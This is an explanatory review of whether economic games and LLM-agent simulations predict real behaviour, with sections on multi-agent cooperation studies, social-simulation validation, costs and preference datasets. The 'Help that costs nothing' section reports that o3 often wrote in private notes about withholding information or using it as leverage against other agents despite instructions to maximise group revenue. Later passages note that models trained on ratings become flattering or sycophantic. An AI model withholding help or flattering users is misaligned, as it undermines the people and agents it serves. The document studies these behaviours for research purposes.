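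Of 48 correlations between a decision in a game and behaviour outside it, one was significant at the 5% level, fewer than the two or three expected by chance (48 × 0.05 = 2.4). LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, a summary of the version published in 2019, counts 40 correlations, probably because it leaves out a measure that combined the three kinds of donation. None of the 40 was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Yet about two-thirds of the correlations between one game decision and another were significant, so the games measured something consistent about the players within a single session.

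The study was too small to rule out a modest link. Each participant met the assistant in only one of the five situations, so each situation had only 44 to 73 people. For some decisions, only half of them had played the relevant role. With 50 people, a study would detect a true correlation of 0.15 less than one time in five. Only six of the 50 people the assistant asked to carry boxes refused, so there was little variation for the games to explain.

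Earlier studies disagree. Of those that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez list, seven found a link between a game and a behaviour in the field, five found none, and fourteen had mixed results. Positive results may be easier to publish. The 2019 version, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, added a systematic review, and, according to LSE, only about a third of the correlations in earlier work were significant.

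Defenders of laboratory work reply that an experiment testing a general theory may not need to resemble anything outside the laboratory, and Levitt and List accept this. For example, a theory that predicts selfish choices in every dictator game is wrong if people give money away in a laboratory, however they behave elsewhere. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also consider laboratory experiments necessary, and limit their criticism to games that claim to measure social preferences.

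Another reply is that the field situations were a poor match for the games, since carrying boxes is not much like dividing £10. This may be true, but it makes the games hard to test, because a supporter can dismiss any missing correlation as a bad match. *Searching for the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) addresses this problem with a guide, based on experts' perceptions, to the field environments relevant to these games.

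A laboratory game may also correctly show how people respond to a rule without showing who is generous. For example, an experiment could establish that fines reduce overfishing even if it cannot identify the people who overfish. Correlations between individuals' choices in two settings do not test this kind of result.

### Ranking language models by their play

The most favourable evidence for games as predictors comes from *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026). The researchers tested 41 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Ten copies of each model, split into two groups of five, played each of six games for five rounds, and the researchers normally repeated this 50 times.

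In the common-pool game, the ten players share 100 units and each can take up to 10. A player earns 1 point for each unit they take, plus 0.3 points for each unit left at the end, so taking one more unit gains them 1 point and loses them 0.3. Each player earns 10 points if everyone takes 10 units, and 30 if nobody takes any.

Kumar and colleagues then used the same models in four teams of two or three agents. The teams worked in sequence to analyse a dataset and write a scientific report, and they shared one computing budget. The four tasks were about animal populations, faulty sensor readings, medical markers and resource mapping. The data were synthetic, so the researchers knew the correct findings. They ran 17,388 simulations, covering 3,473 combinations of model and conditions. Another language model scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

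The analysis controlled for each model's size, whether it was a reasoning variant, and its scores on three benchmarks of instruction-following, knowledge and mathematics. It also controlled for conditions such as the task, the budget and the team size. The table shows the change in score associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each behaviour, with the other behaviours held constant.

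| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: effort, when the lowest effort limits everyone's reward | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Collective risk: contributions to prevent a shared loss | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-ring: units taken from a shared pool to improve one's own part of a joint product | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Common pool: units taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (could be zero) |
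| Common pool with fines: units taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Public goods: contributions to one's own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative profiles predict how well teams perform, beyond what general ability explains. They claim only an association, since some unmeasured ability could affect both. Behaviour in the games does seem to be informative about the models, but more cooperation does not always go with better reports. Models that contributed more in the public goods game produced less accurate and less complete work. The effects on accuracy are small.

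Only the O-ring behaviour has a clear effect in the same direction on all three scores, but it is hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues treat low withdrawals as conserving a shared resource, but players have to withdraw something to do their part. By the game's formula, if all ten players withdraw 5 units each, the project fails and each loses 5 points. If they withdraw 6 units each, it succeeds and each earns 20 − 6 = 14 points, while at 10 units each earns 10. Withdrawing less can therefore be more or less cooperative, depending on how much players were withdrawing to begin with.

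The two large effects on quality, +0.651 and −0.520, probably arise because models that take a lot without fines also take a lot with them. When two measures nearly match, a regression can give them large opposite effects that depend on the few models where the measures differ. A model one standard deviation above average on both measures would score only 0.131 higher on quality.

The margins of error are probably too narrow as well, because the formula treats the roughly 85 conditions per model as separate evidence and has no term for other differences between models. A model's behaviour in the games is the same in all its science runs, so the comparison rests on 41 models, with eleven measures of each. A more direct test would be to fit the formula to 30 of the models and use it to rank the other 11.

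One result suggests that changing how a model plays games may not change how it performs on other tasks. Prompting agents to think about what others know and want moved their play closer to the best outcome for the group. In the science tasks, the same kind of prompt slightly improved completeness but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality.

The games are quick to run, however. One round of all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single science run. Kumar and colleagues estimate that about 20 repetitions give a reliable profile, which takes about as long as three science runs. Even a rough ranking could help researchers decide which models to test further.

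Rankings can also change with group size within a single type of game. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies as code, some collective (putting the group first) and others selfish. In a common-pool game with four players, Gemini's strategies did well in any mixture. With 64 players, even a group using only Gemini's collective strategies reached just half the possible welfare, while the other two models' collective strategies still did well. Someone who tested the models only in groups of four could have chosen the wrong one for a larger group.

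Willis and colleagues also simulated users who copy whichever model and attitude earn more. The table shows how much of the possible welfare remained at the end.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% |

In the public goods game, contributions are doubled and shared equally among all players. A player who contributes 1 point gets back 2/4 = 0.5 points in a group of four, but only 2/64 ≈ 0.03 in a group of 64. Increasing the group size therefore also strengthened the temptation to defect. Willis and colleagues offer their results as signs of risks and of differences between models, not as precise predictions about deployed systems.

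### Help that costs nothing

A standard social dilemma always contains a motive to defect, so an agent that doesn't cooperate may only be following its incentives. Yadav, Black and Sourbut removed that motive in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026). Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information, and each needed four pieces to complete a task. They could request pieces from each other, and sending a piece left the sender's own payoff unchanged, so greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) were both zero. Every agent's instructions were to maximise the group's total revenue.

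A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by always asking, sending and submitting promptly. To find out why language models fell short, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. Automating requests meant a model mainly had to respond to others, while automating replies meant it only had to ask for what it needed and submit finished tasks. The table shows the output of five of the eight models as a percentage of the program's.

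| Model | Normal conditions | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

OpenAI's o3 performed almost perfectly when the system answered its requests, but badly when it had to answer other agents. In 39% of its private notes, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage. Giving senders a bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece of information they sent nearly tripled o3's output. Gemini-2.5-Flash, by contrast, usually shared information but was poor at requesting it or completing tasks.

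Withholding may not explain every failure. Under normal conditions, o3-mini truthfully answered about 95% of requests, yet its output fell by two-thirds when the system made the requests automatically, perhaps because it could not handle so many at once. The title's suggestion that more capable models cooperate less is also uncertain. The correlation between general capability and output was 0.16, but with eight models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

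Yadav and colleagues do not report how the same models play a Prisoner's Dilemma, so that game might still have ranked them correctly. But it could not have shown that o3 fails to share even when it loses nothing by sharing. An agent that defects in the dilemma might be helpful when helping requires no sacrifice, or it might behave like o3. In an office or a public service, many chances to help another person's AI system probably require very little sacrifice, so a model of such places would have to distinguish between these two kinds of agent.

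### Similar averages and different individuals

Some simulations use language models as stand-ins for people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works against data from an earlier experiment, in which people repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. They reused its rules and networks. Two cooperators got 7 points each, a lone defector got 10, and anyone whose neighbour defected got nothing. Defecting therefore gained a player 3 points against a cooperator (greed) but nothing against a defector (no fear). The prompts called the moves "green" and "brown" to make it less likely that a model would recognise the game.

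The researchers compared nine open-weight models on a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each. The models cooperated at very different rates. For the rest of the study, the researchers used a version of Meta's Llama 4 because its average cooperation rate was closest to the human average, so its fit to human behaviour on the grid is partly a result of that choice. They then added a network of 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours, and versions of both networks in which the neighbours changed every round.

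| Network | Average cooperation: people | Average cooperation: model | Spread between individuals: people | Spread between individuals: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Uneven network | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

The spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates. The simulated averages differed from the human ones by 0.04 to 0.09, and simulated cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people. But in three of the four cases, the simulated players varied much less than the human ones.

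The exception was the uneven network, where the spread was about right. Even there, hypothetical players who chose at random, with the human average as their probability of cooperating, matched the distribution of human cooperation rates better than Llama 4 did. Their distance from it was 0.074, against 0.091 for Llama 4, where 0 is a perfect match. These players had the advantage of starting from the correct average.

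The model's decision rules differed more from the human ones. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured how likely players were to cooperate given their own last move and the share of neighbours who had just cooperated. On the grid, the model's probabilities for players who had just cooperated differed from the human ones by about 0.4. For players who had defected, the model's trend was the opposite of the human one. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players reduced the 0.4 difference to about 0.26, but the decision rules still did not match the human ones.

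People and models played the same game, so the mismatch did not come from moving to a richer setting. Even in a game with two moves, researchers who want language models to represent residents, voters or customers would need to check more than the average. The study covers one experiment and a limited set of prompts, and newer models might match people better.

### Which predictions a societal model needs

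A company choosing the most cooperative of several AI models needs only a ranking. A societal model also needs estimates of how much harm each system does, which a ranking does not provide. An average can be enough to forecast a total, such as the load on a shared server, as long as the rules stay the same. But a societal model has to compare different rules, so it also has to represent individual behaviour.

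Suppose that the 100 residents of the town with the disputed bars are quiet on their way home on 70% of nights, on average. Each resident might be quiet on 70% of nights, or 70 residents might always be quiet and 30 never. The average noise is the same in both cases. But if the town bans anyone caught making noise five times, all 100 residents eventually lose access to the bars in the first case, and only 30 do in the second.

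The model has to connect conduct to preferences, though it doesn't have to predict which named residents will be noisy. If the 30 noisy residents all belong to the forty who value late closing at 5 points, they lose far more from the ban than if they all belong to the sixty who value it at 0. The modeller also has to know how residents and their AI systems would respond to a new rule, since some residents might become quieter after a warning and the AI systems might negotiate differently.

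Researchers could test whether games help with this kind of prediction by running the same agents under two different rules, both in a simple game and in a richer setting where the agents represent people whose preferences the researchers have measured. The game would be a good substitute for that purpose if the change of rule in the game predicted which groups of people gained and lost in the richer setting, and by roughly how much. Ranking the agents correctly under each rule would not be enough, because the order could stay the same while one group lost far more than the game predicted.

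## Case reports: attempts to simulate whole economies and societies

Some researchers have tried to build richer settings, with simulated taxpayers, shoppers or social media users whose choices add up to an economy or a society. Five of these attempts, one about taxes and four with LLM agents, differ in how close they came to a societal model.

### A tax system learned by trial and error

Governments can rarely experiment with real taxes, so *The AI Economist* simulates an economy in which workers and a government learn by reinforcement learning. The workers learn to earn a living under the current taxes. The government, called the social planner, learns to set tax rates for income brackets much like those of the American income tax. According to the first paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), neither side starts with any knowledge of economic theory.

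The workers' preferences come from a formula. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, a worker's utility rises with after-tax income *C*, by less and less as income grows, and falls in proportion to labour *L*. A standard formula with these properties is

*u* = (*C*^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − *L*

where η sets how quickly extra income loses its value. If η is 0.5, raising a poor worker's income from 100 to 121 coins adds 2 points, and so does raising a richer worker's income from 400 to 441. The designers assumed this function instead of estimating it from data. Every worker has the same η, so the formula leaves out differences in how much people value extra money.

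Training is unstable because the best tax depends on how workers behave, and their best behaviour depends on the tax. The designers therefore trained the workers under random taxes before adding the planner.

They could check the result in a very simple one-step economy, for which the economist Emmanuel Saez had derived the best tax schedule. The planner's schedule matched his to within statistical noise. No such formula exists for their more complex economies, so they compared the planner with other tax systems. In a later paper with the same short title, *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) report that the planner achieved higher total utility and a better balance of equality and productivity, even though the workers learned to game its taxes.

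The match with Saez's formula is good evidence that the learning method works. But neither test compared the simulated workers with real taxpayers, who might move abroad or hire an accountant. According to the 2026 survey, the planner's advantage depends on people responding only in ways the model includes, and on which welfare function the designers choose.

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) continued the project with a version that drew on data. The paper states that it does not endorse using the learned policies for actual policymaking.

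### Four societies of language-model agents

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), the published version of the review discussed in earlier sections, covers 35 simulations. Larooij and Törnberg found them through a database search on 27 March 2025, which returned 209 papers, and by following the references of the relevant ones. They included simulations of human behaviour in which several LLM agents affected each other, and excluded systems built mainly to complete tasks. One person classified all the papers.

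As their main check, fourteen simulations used resemblance to well-known social patterns, twelve used the judgement of people or language models, and twelve used comparisons with human data. Some had more than one main check, so these groups overlap. The reviewers asked whether each check tested what the simulation was supposed to explain, used evidence from real people and held up over repeated runs. Even the simulations that used human data rarely met this standard.

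Four simulations from the sample show the range.

| Simulation | What the agents do | Data on real people | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | React to posts on simulated social media | Behaviour on social media | How information spreads, and whether users copy earlier likes and dislikes |
| LMAgent | Shop online and talk to each other | Amazon purchase histories | Purchases that the agents had not been shown, plus ratings by people and GPT-4 |
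| Digital Representatives | Stand in for particular people in group decisions | Opinions and critiques linked to demographic profiles | Whether an agent's critiques match the person's own |
| Project Sid | Live together in the game Minecraft | No rigorous comparison | Whether agents take on different roles, understand rules and spread a religion |

OASIS reproduced a herd effect known from Reddit, where an early like or dislike influences later votes. According to the preprint of Larooij and Törnberg's review, the effect was stronger among the agents than among people. The simulation therefore got the direction of the effect right but overstated its size. A website that used it to decide whether to hide early votes would probably overestimate the benefit. These checks also cover only how users influence each other and don't measure how well the platform serves their differing preferences.

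LMAgent gave each agent part of a customer's purchase history and tested whether the agent would make the customer's remaining purchases. This is validation in the strict sense, but only for the same customers in the same kind of shop. It can't show how they would respond to a new rule, such as a ban on personalised prices. Another team later compared its own agents with LMAgent's.

Digital Representatives, a 2023 NeurIPS workshop paper, comes closest to a societal model. It combines data on individuals, agents that represent different people, and a collective decision. A language model judged whether the agents' critiques matched those of the real people, so it could have missed mistakes that it shared with the agents. Even agents that represent people accurately can reach decisions that serve many people badly, for example by always outvoting the same minority.

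Project Sid, whose full title includes the phrase "toward AI civilization", has the widest scope of the four. Its designers chose the agents' starting traits, then observed whether the agents' roles suited those traits and whether the resulting society looked human. Larooij and Törnberg consider this a loose form of validation.

### Many mechanisms can produce the same result

Matching real data is a good start, but very different models can match the same data. Suppose that 40 of the 100 residents in the town with the disputed bars support late closing, and three more come to support it within a month. Some may have changed their minds independently, and others may have copied their neighbours. If *s* is the current number of supporters, a simple model of the expected number of new supporters is

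(100 − *s*) × (*p* + *q* × *s*/100)

where *p* is the monthly chance that an opponent independently has a change of mind, and *q* is the strength of imitation. The table gives three versions with invented values.

| | *p* | *q* | New supporters in month 1 | New supporters in month 2 | Month 1 if residents can't see each other's views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent thinking | 0.05 | 0 | 3 | 2.9 | 3 |
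| A mixture | 0.01 | 0.1 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Pure imitation | 0 | 0.125 | 3 | 3.1 | 0 |

All three versions fit the first month perfectly, and a second month of data would hardly help tell them apart. But they make completely different predictions about what would happen if the town stopped publishing opinion polls and residents no longer knew what others thought. To predict the effect of such a rule, a town would need to observe what happens when a rule changes, or measure imitation directly.

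This example has only two adjustable numbers. Larooij and Törnberg recall the mathematician John von Neumann's joke that "with four parameters I can fit an elephant". A simulation with language models has many more adjustable parts, and some don't look like parameters.

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how prompt format affects cooperation in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They told the agents to be strategic and maximise their payoff, and wrote this instruction as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table without changing its meaning. They ran each version 30 times. Changing the format alone shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The same change shifted another leading model's rate by only 1 point.

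A researcher could therefore bring an agent's cooperation rate close to the human average just by reformatting the agent's description. That match would not be evidence that the agent cooperates for the reasons people do. Researchers can also get a closer match by choosing among language models, as Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues did when they picked the model whose average cooperation was closest to the human average.

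In a second test, Ye and colleagues simulated a social network. Polarisation changed when they altered how strongly the network linked like-minded users or which users had the most connections. These are substantive features of a network, so some change is reasonable. To draw conclusions about a real network, researchers would need to take these features from data on that network.

### Convincing conversation

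An LLM agent playing a resident may complain convincingly about noise but vote, move house or obey a rule in ways that real residents would not, so agents' fluent explanations can make a simulation seem realistic without showing that their behaviour is. Larooij and Törnberg found that researchers often checked the style of the agents' writing even when the simulation was about something else. In a model of how a recommendation algorithm affects social media users, they would rather researchers checked what the simulated users share and whom they follow.

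Style is also a weaker test than it appears, because human judges often can't tell generated text from human writing even though statistical comparisons show clear differences. Language models write longer, politer and more articulate messages than people do.

Small errors in conduct can matter far more than errors of style because the agents react to each other. Suppose each person who receives a rumour passes it on to 0.9 new people on average. One initial recipient then leads to about 10 recipients in total, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If simulated people pass it on to 1.1 others instead, the rumour tends to spread until it runs out of new people to reach. An error of about a fifth in individual behaviour changes the outcome for the whole society. The exaggerated herd effect in OASIS could have similar consequences.

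### What the language model has already read

A language model's training data may also contain the result that a simulation is supposed to predict. In WarAgent, another simulation in the review, agents act as countries in the world wars, and its designers compared the agents' alliances and declarations of war with the historical record. The models' training data almost certainly covered these wars. The designers sensibly tested how the results changed when they revealed the countries' identities, but a model might still recognise a country from a detailed description.

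Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is in experiments on social conventions. In a naming game, two agents each choose a name and score if the names match. They then play with other partners, and eventually the whole population may settle on one name. Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues observed this among language models and described it as a convention that emerged without central direction.

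Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg, who also co-wrote the review, objected that the models might be reproducing text from their training data. When shown the instructions, a model identified a coordination game and predicted rapid agreement.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that knowing the game does not reveal which name will win. They asked several models whether the game was against one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. If each pair kept the first name that worked, as the models recommended, different pairs would keep different names and the population might never agree. Small groups of agents committed to a different name could also overturn an established one. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents sometimes abandoned an agreed name without any such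 group.

This is a good reply to the claim that the models were following a memorized script. It is weaker evidence about people, because the models could have learned from their training data to repeat successful choices. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept this possibility and concede that the problem may be serious in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In their informal tests in early 2024, most models gave published research as the basis for their choices.

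Validating a simulation against published patterns is therefore risky, although 14 of the 35 simulations relied mainly on them. Results that were unpublished when the model was trained are a much safer standard.

### The case for simulated people

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue that researchers can overcome these problems. They review studies that use language models in place of human research subjects. The largest tested GPT-4 on 70 preregistered experiments with representative samples of Americans, including data that were not public when the model was trained. GPT-4 scored 91% at predicting the average effects of the experimental treatments, after an adjustment for measurement error. Ordinary people scored 84% on the same predictions, and an older model, GPT-3.5, scored 82%.

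These scores appear to be correlations, although Anthis and colleagues describe them as shares of the variation explained. One version of GPT-3 scored −9%, and a share cannot be negative. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to explaining about 83% of the variation (0.91² ≈ 0.83), which is still impressive. The study did not report how the model did on the experiments that people found hard to predict, where a simulation would be most useful.

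In another study, researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for an hour or two each and gave the transcripts to language models. The models predicted each person's survey answers 85% as well as the person's own answers from two weeks earlier did. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the models would get 68% right. Such interviews could give a societal model the preferences of real people.

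Anthis and colleagues identify five remaining problems:

- **Too little diversity.** In a game where players request between 11 and 20 points and gain a bonus for asking for exactly one less than their opponent, language models almost always chose 19 or 20. People chose a much wider range, with a median of 17.
- **Bias.** A simulation may misrepresent particular groups, for example by making every member of a group alike.
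- **Sycophancy.** Models trained to please users tend to be more agreeable and trusting than people.
- **Alien mechanisms.** A model may give humanlike answers for reasons that no human would have.
- **Poor generalisation.** Accuracy may drop for populations or situations that researchers have not studied much.

They propose remedies such as richer descriptions of individuals, further training on social science data, and preregistered predictions. They think simulations are already good enough for pilot studies and exploring ideas, where mistakes do little harm, but consider simulating large-scale policy changes one of the hardest uses.

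Their best evidence comes from agents that answer questions without interacting with each other. The review by Larooij and Törnberg deliberately left out such studies, so the two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. A model could predict every resident's survey answers and still fail to predict what happens when the residents argue, copy each other and vote.

Ye and colleagues also accept simulations as a source of ideas if the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, model or run. They ask for broader checks for claims about mechanisms, and the broadest for policy recommendations. Each extra check requires more runs, which raises the cost.

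### What scale and detail cost

Larooij and Törnberg work through the cost of a fairly small simulation. A hundred agents each have 10 interactions per step for 100 steps, which requires 100,000 calls to a language model. Each call uses 100 tokens of input and 100 of output, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. At the prices of June 2025, the total for one run was:

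- with GPT-4.1 nano, $1 for input and $4 for output, or $5;
- with GPT-4.1, $20 for input and $80 for output, or $100.

Running every combination of two parameters with ten values each, ten times over, would take 1,000 runs. This would cost $5,000 with the cheaper model. The review gives the cost with GPT-4.1 as half a million dollars, but 1,000 runs at $100 each come to $100,000. Each additional parameter with ten values would multiply the cost by ten.

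A hundred tokens is a short paragraph, too little to describe a person in detail. The next table extends the calculation to 10,000 agents and to 10,000 tokens of input per call, which is enough for a long interview transcript.

| Agents | Input per call | One run, GPT-4.1 nano | One run, GPT-4.1 | 1,000 runs, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 tokens | $5 | $100 | $100,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 tokens | $104 | $2,080 | $2.08 million |
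| 10,000 | 100 tokens | $500 | $10,000 | $10 million |
| 10,000 | 10,000 tokens | $10,400 | $208,000 | $208 million |

Prices change quickly, so the ratios are more useful than the dollar amounts. For about $10,000, researchers could run a society of 10,000 thinly described agents once with GPT-4.1, a society of 100 agents with long transcripts nearly five times, or the original small simulation 100 times. The large society would look the most impressive, but researchers could not tell from a single run whether its result was due to chance.

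The table is based on each agent having 10 interactions per step, however large the society is. If every agent interacted with every other agent, 100 agents would need 9,900 calls per step and 1,000 agents would need 999,000, about a hundred times as many.

Researchers can avoid much of this cost by giving up detail. Willis and colleagues used strategies written as code as their players, so they did not have to call a language model during play. Creating the 9,216 strategies took about 18,400 calls, one to describe each strategy and one to program it. They tested groups of up to 256 players over 20 rounds and ran each mixture of collective and selfish strategies 200 times. If they tested every possible mixture with 256 players, testing one model's strategies in one type of game required about 263 million decisions. At the review's prices, using a language model for each decision would have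 cost about $13,000 with GPT-4.1 nano and about $263,000 with GPT-4.1.

In exchange, their players can't talk, have only two possible actions and know only how many others cooperated in the previous round. Yadav and colleagues let their agents send each other messages and make a new decision every round, but used groups of only ten.

A simple game needs far fewer calls. Thirty runs of the two-player game used by Ye and colleagues take 600 decisions (2 × 10 × 30). At one call per decision, the 100,000 calls needed for one run of the review's small society would be enough for 166 such experiments. Researchers could vary the wording, the memory and the model, and learn which of them matter, before the larger simulation had finished one run.

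### What stopped each attempt

Cost can't fully explain why so many simulations rest on a single run. At $5 a run, thirty repetitions of the small society would cost $150. Many of the 35 simulations predate these prices and probably cost more to run, but a researcher who had to report repeated runs could often have cut the cost by using fewer agents. For the cheaper simulations, a better explanation seems to be that reviewers and readers rarely demand repeated runs.

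The five attempts stopped for different reasons. The AI Economist lacked evidence that real taxpayers would respond as its simulated workers did. Tax records could help estimate how people responded to past taxes, but not how they would respond to a schedule no government has tried. Lack of reward does not seem to have been the problem, since the project led to several papers and still has its own section in a 2026 survey. Distance from economics was not the main obstacle either, because the designers tested their planner against an economist's formula. Their simple economy was also the only one with a known answer, which supports the scientific case for simple models.

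OASIS and LMAgent could check their simulations against existing online records of posts, votes and purchases, as the data explanation would predict. The available records also seem to influence what researchers measure. A purchase history shows what someone bought, but not whether different shop rules would have served them better.

Digital Representatives needed rarer data, namely the opinions of identifiable kinds of people on questions that a group had to decide. It shows that when such data exist, researchers can build a small model with several features of a societal model. Its designers could extend it by asking the people represented whether they accept the decisions their agents reached, and by repeating the test under another voting rule.

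Project Sid's designers invented the agents' traits, so missing data did not stop them. The project also attracted attention despite weak validation. Larooij and Törnberg included preprints in their review partly because preprints are visible and influential. If a simulated civilisation can become well known without being rigorously compared with people, its designers have little reason to make that comparison.

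## Data from real people and deployed systems, and who can get it

A societal model needs data on what different groups want, how people use their AI agents, and how those agents deal with one another. Researchers can now download a good deal of preference data, but companies hold most records of AI use, and open records of agents that represent different people seem very scarce.

### What different people want

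PRISM is probably the best open dataset on individual preferences. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues introduced it in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries. Participants described their background and values in a survey, then talked to language models, often about controversial subjects. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, each linked to a profile of the person who gave it. Anyone can download the dataset, under terms that forbid attempts to identify participants.

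The researchers matched only the British and American samples, of about 300 people each, to the census. The other 900 or so people came from 33 national studies, with about 27 people in each. If half of a random sample of 27 people hold some view, the 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points, compared with 6 for a sample of 300. So PRISM can show that people around the world disagree, but not how opinion divides within most countries.

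Kirk and colleagues also used PRISM to study collective choice. They let a small sample of participants choose the language model with the highest average rating, then calculated how well that choice suited everyone else. When 100 white Americans chose, the average rating across the whole American sample appeared to be higher than when a representative 100 chose, but non-white participants did worse. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice among four. The study uses real preferences and a simple institution, but its AI systems do not interact. It also averages people's ratings, which the researchers acknowledge are hard to compare between people, as in the town with the disputed bars.

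Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, to compare four models in conversation without knowing which was which. They preferred models trained on PRISM ratings to an ordinary one, but a model adapted to each person's own ratings did only slightly better than one trained on everybody's. The average participant had supplied only about five conversations, so this small difference does not show that people want the same things. Training on the ratings also made the models more flattering, which people rewarded in short tests, so a high rating does not prove that a model served them well.

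Newer datasets fill some of PRISM's gaps. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than language models' answers. Its open dataset, Community Alignment, therefore asks people to compare answers chosen to differ. The paper's 2025 preprint reports that at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. This lets researchers measure disagreement about the same question, which is harder in PRISM because participants wrote their own prompts. The five countries are the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy, according to *PALMs* (2026), which trains a separate model for each.

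For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 Americans and Germans to rate answers to gender-related prompts. They found disagreement in 85% of cases, but they counted any difference on a five-point scale, so many of the disagreements may be minor. OpenAI has released CoVal, a dataset in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked answers and wrote their own criteria for a good answer. *PLURAL* (2026) uses a language model to turn each person's replies to an international values survey into preferences between invented answers.

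| Dataset | Size | Countries | Main gap for a societal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people | Participants born in 75 | Few people in most countries |
| PRISM-X | 530 of the same people | 52 | About 65% did not take part again |
| Community Alignment | 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each | 5 | Preferences between chatbot answers only |
| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 people | 2 | One subject, with about three raters per answer |
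| CoVal | About 1,000 people | 19 | Participants had to read English |
| *PLURAL* | 2,000 people, about 500,000 comparisons | 20 | A language model generated the comparisons |

Interviews can reveal more about a person than ratings. An example is the study of 1,052 Americans that Anthis and colleagues cited. Its researchers have since repeated the analysis with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the model predicted each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and their choices in five economic games played for real money.

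| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly | Average error in the games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, or average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own responses two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Interviews helped the model predict people's opinions but not their choices in the games, where simulated people stayed closer than real people to the choice that earned the most money. A modeller could use such interviews to learn what the town's residents think about late closing, but would need other evidence of how they would bargain or vote. The interviews could be much shorter, since survey accuracy fell only to 67.1% when researchers removed 80% of each transcript.

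Park and colleagues have not released the interviews. Academic researchers can apply for the survey and game responses with names removed, and the code is public. Several of the researchers have since founded companies that sell simulations of people, or hold shares in such companies, but the participants consented only to academic use of their data.

Collecting preferences is not very expensive. PRISM's participants received about £15,750 in total, based on its reported hourly rate, and Park and colleagues paid theirs about $63,000. These sums exclude staff, software and recruitment fees. At PRISM's rate, paying all 100 residents of the town to take a 70-minute survey would cost £1,050. A lack of preference data therefore does not fully explain why societal models are scarce. But most available data concern chatbot answers or general values, so modellers would have to ask people about the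 particular outcomes that their institutions decide.

### How people use AI systems

AI companies publish a lot of data on how people use their products, mostly as totals and percentages. For OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), automated tools sorted about a million conversations by subject, so no researcher had to read them. To link use with occupation, the research team worked in a secure system that released results only for groups of at least 100 people. Anthropic's Economic Index groups Claude conversations by type of work and publishes the resulting tables.

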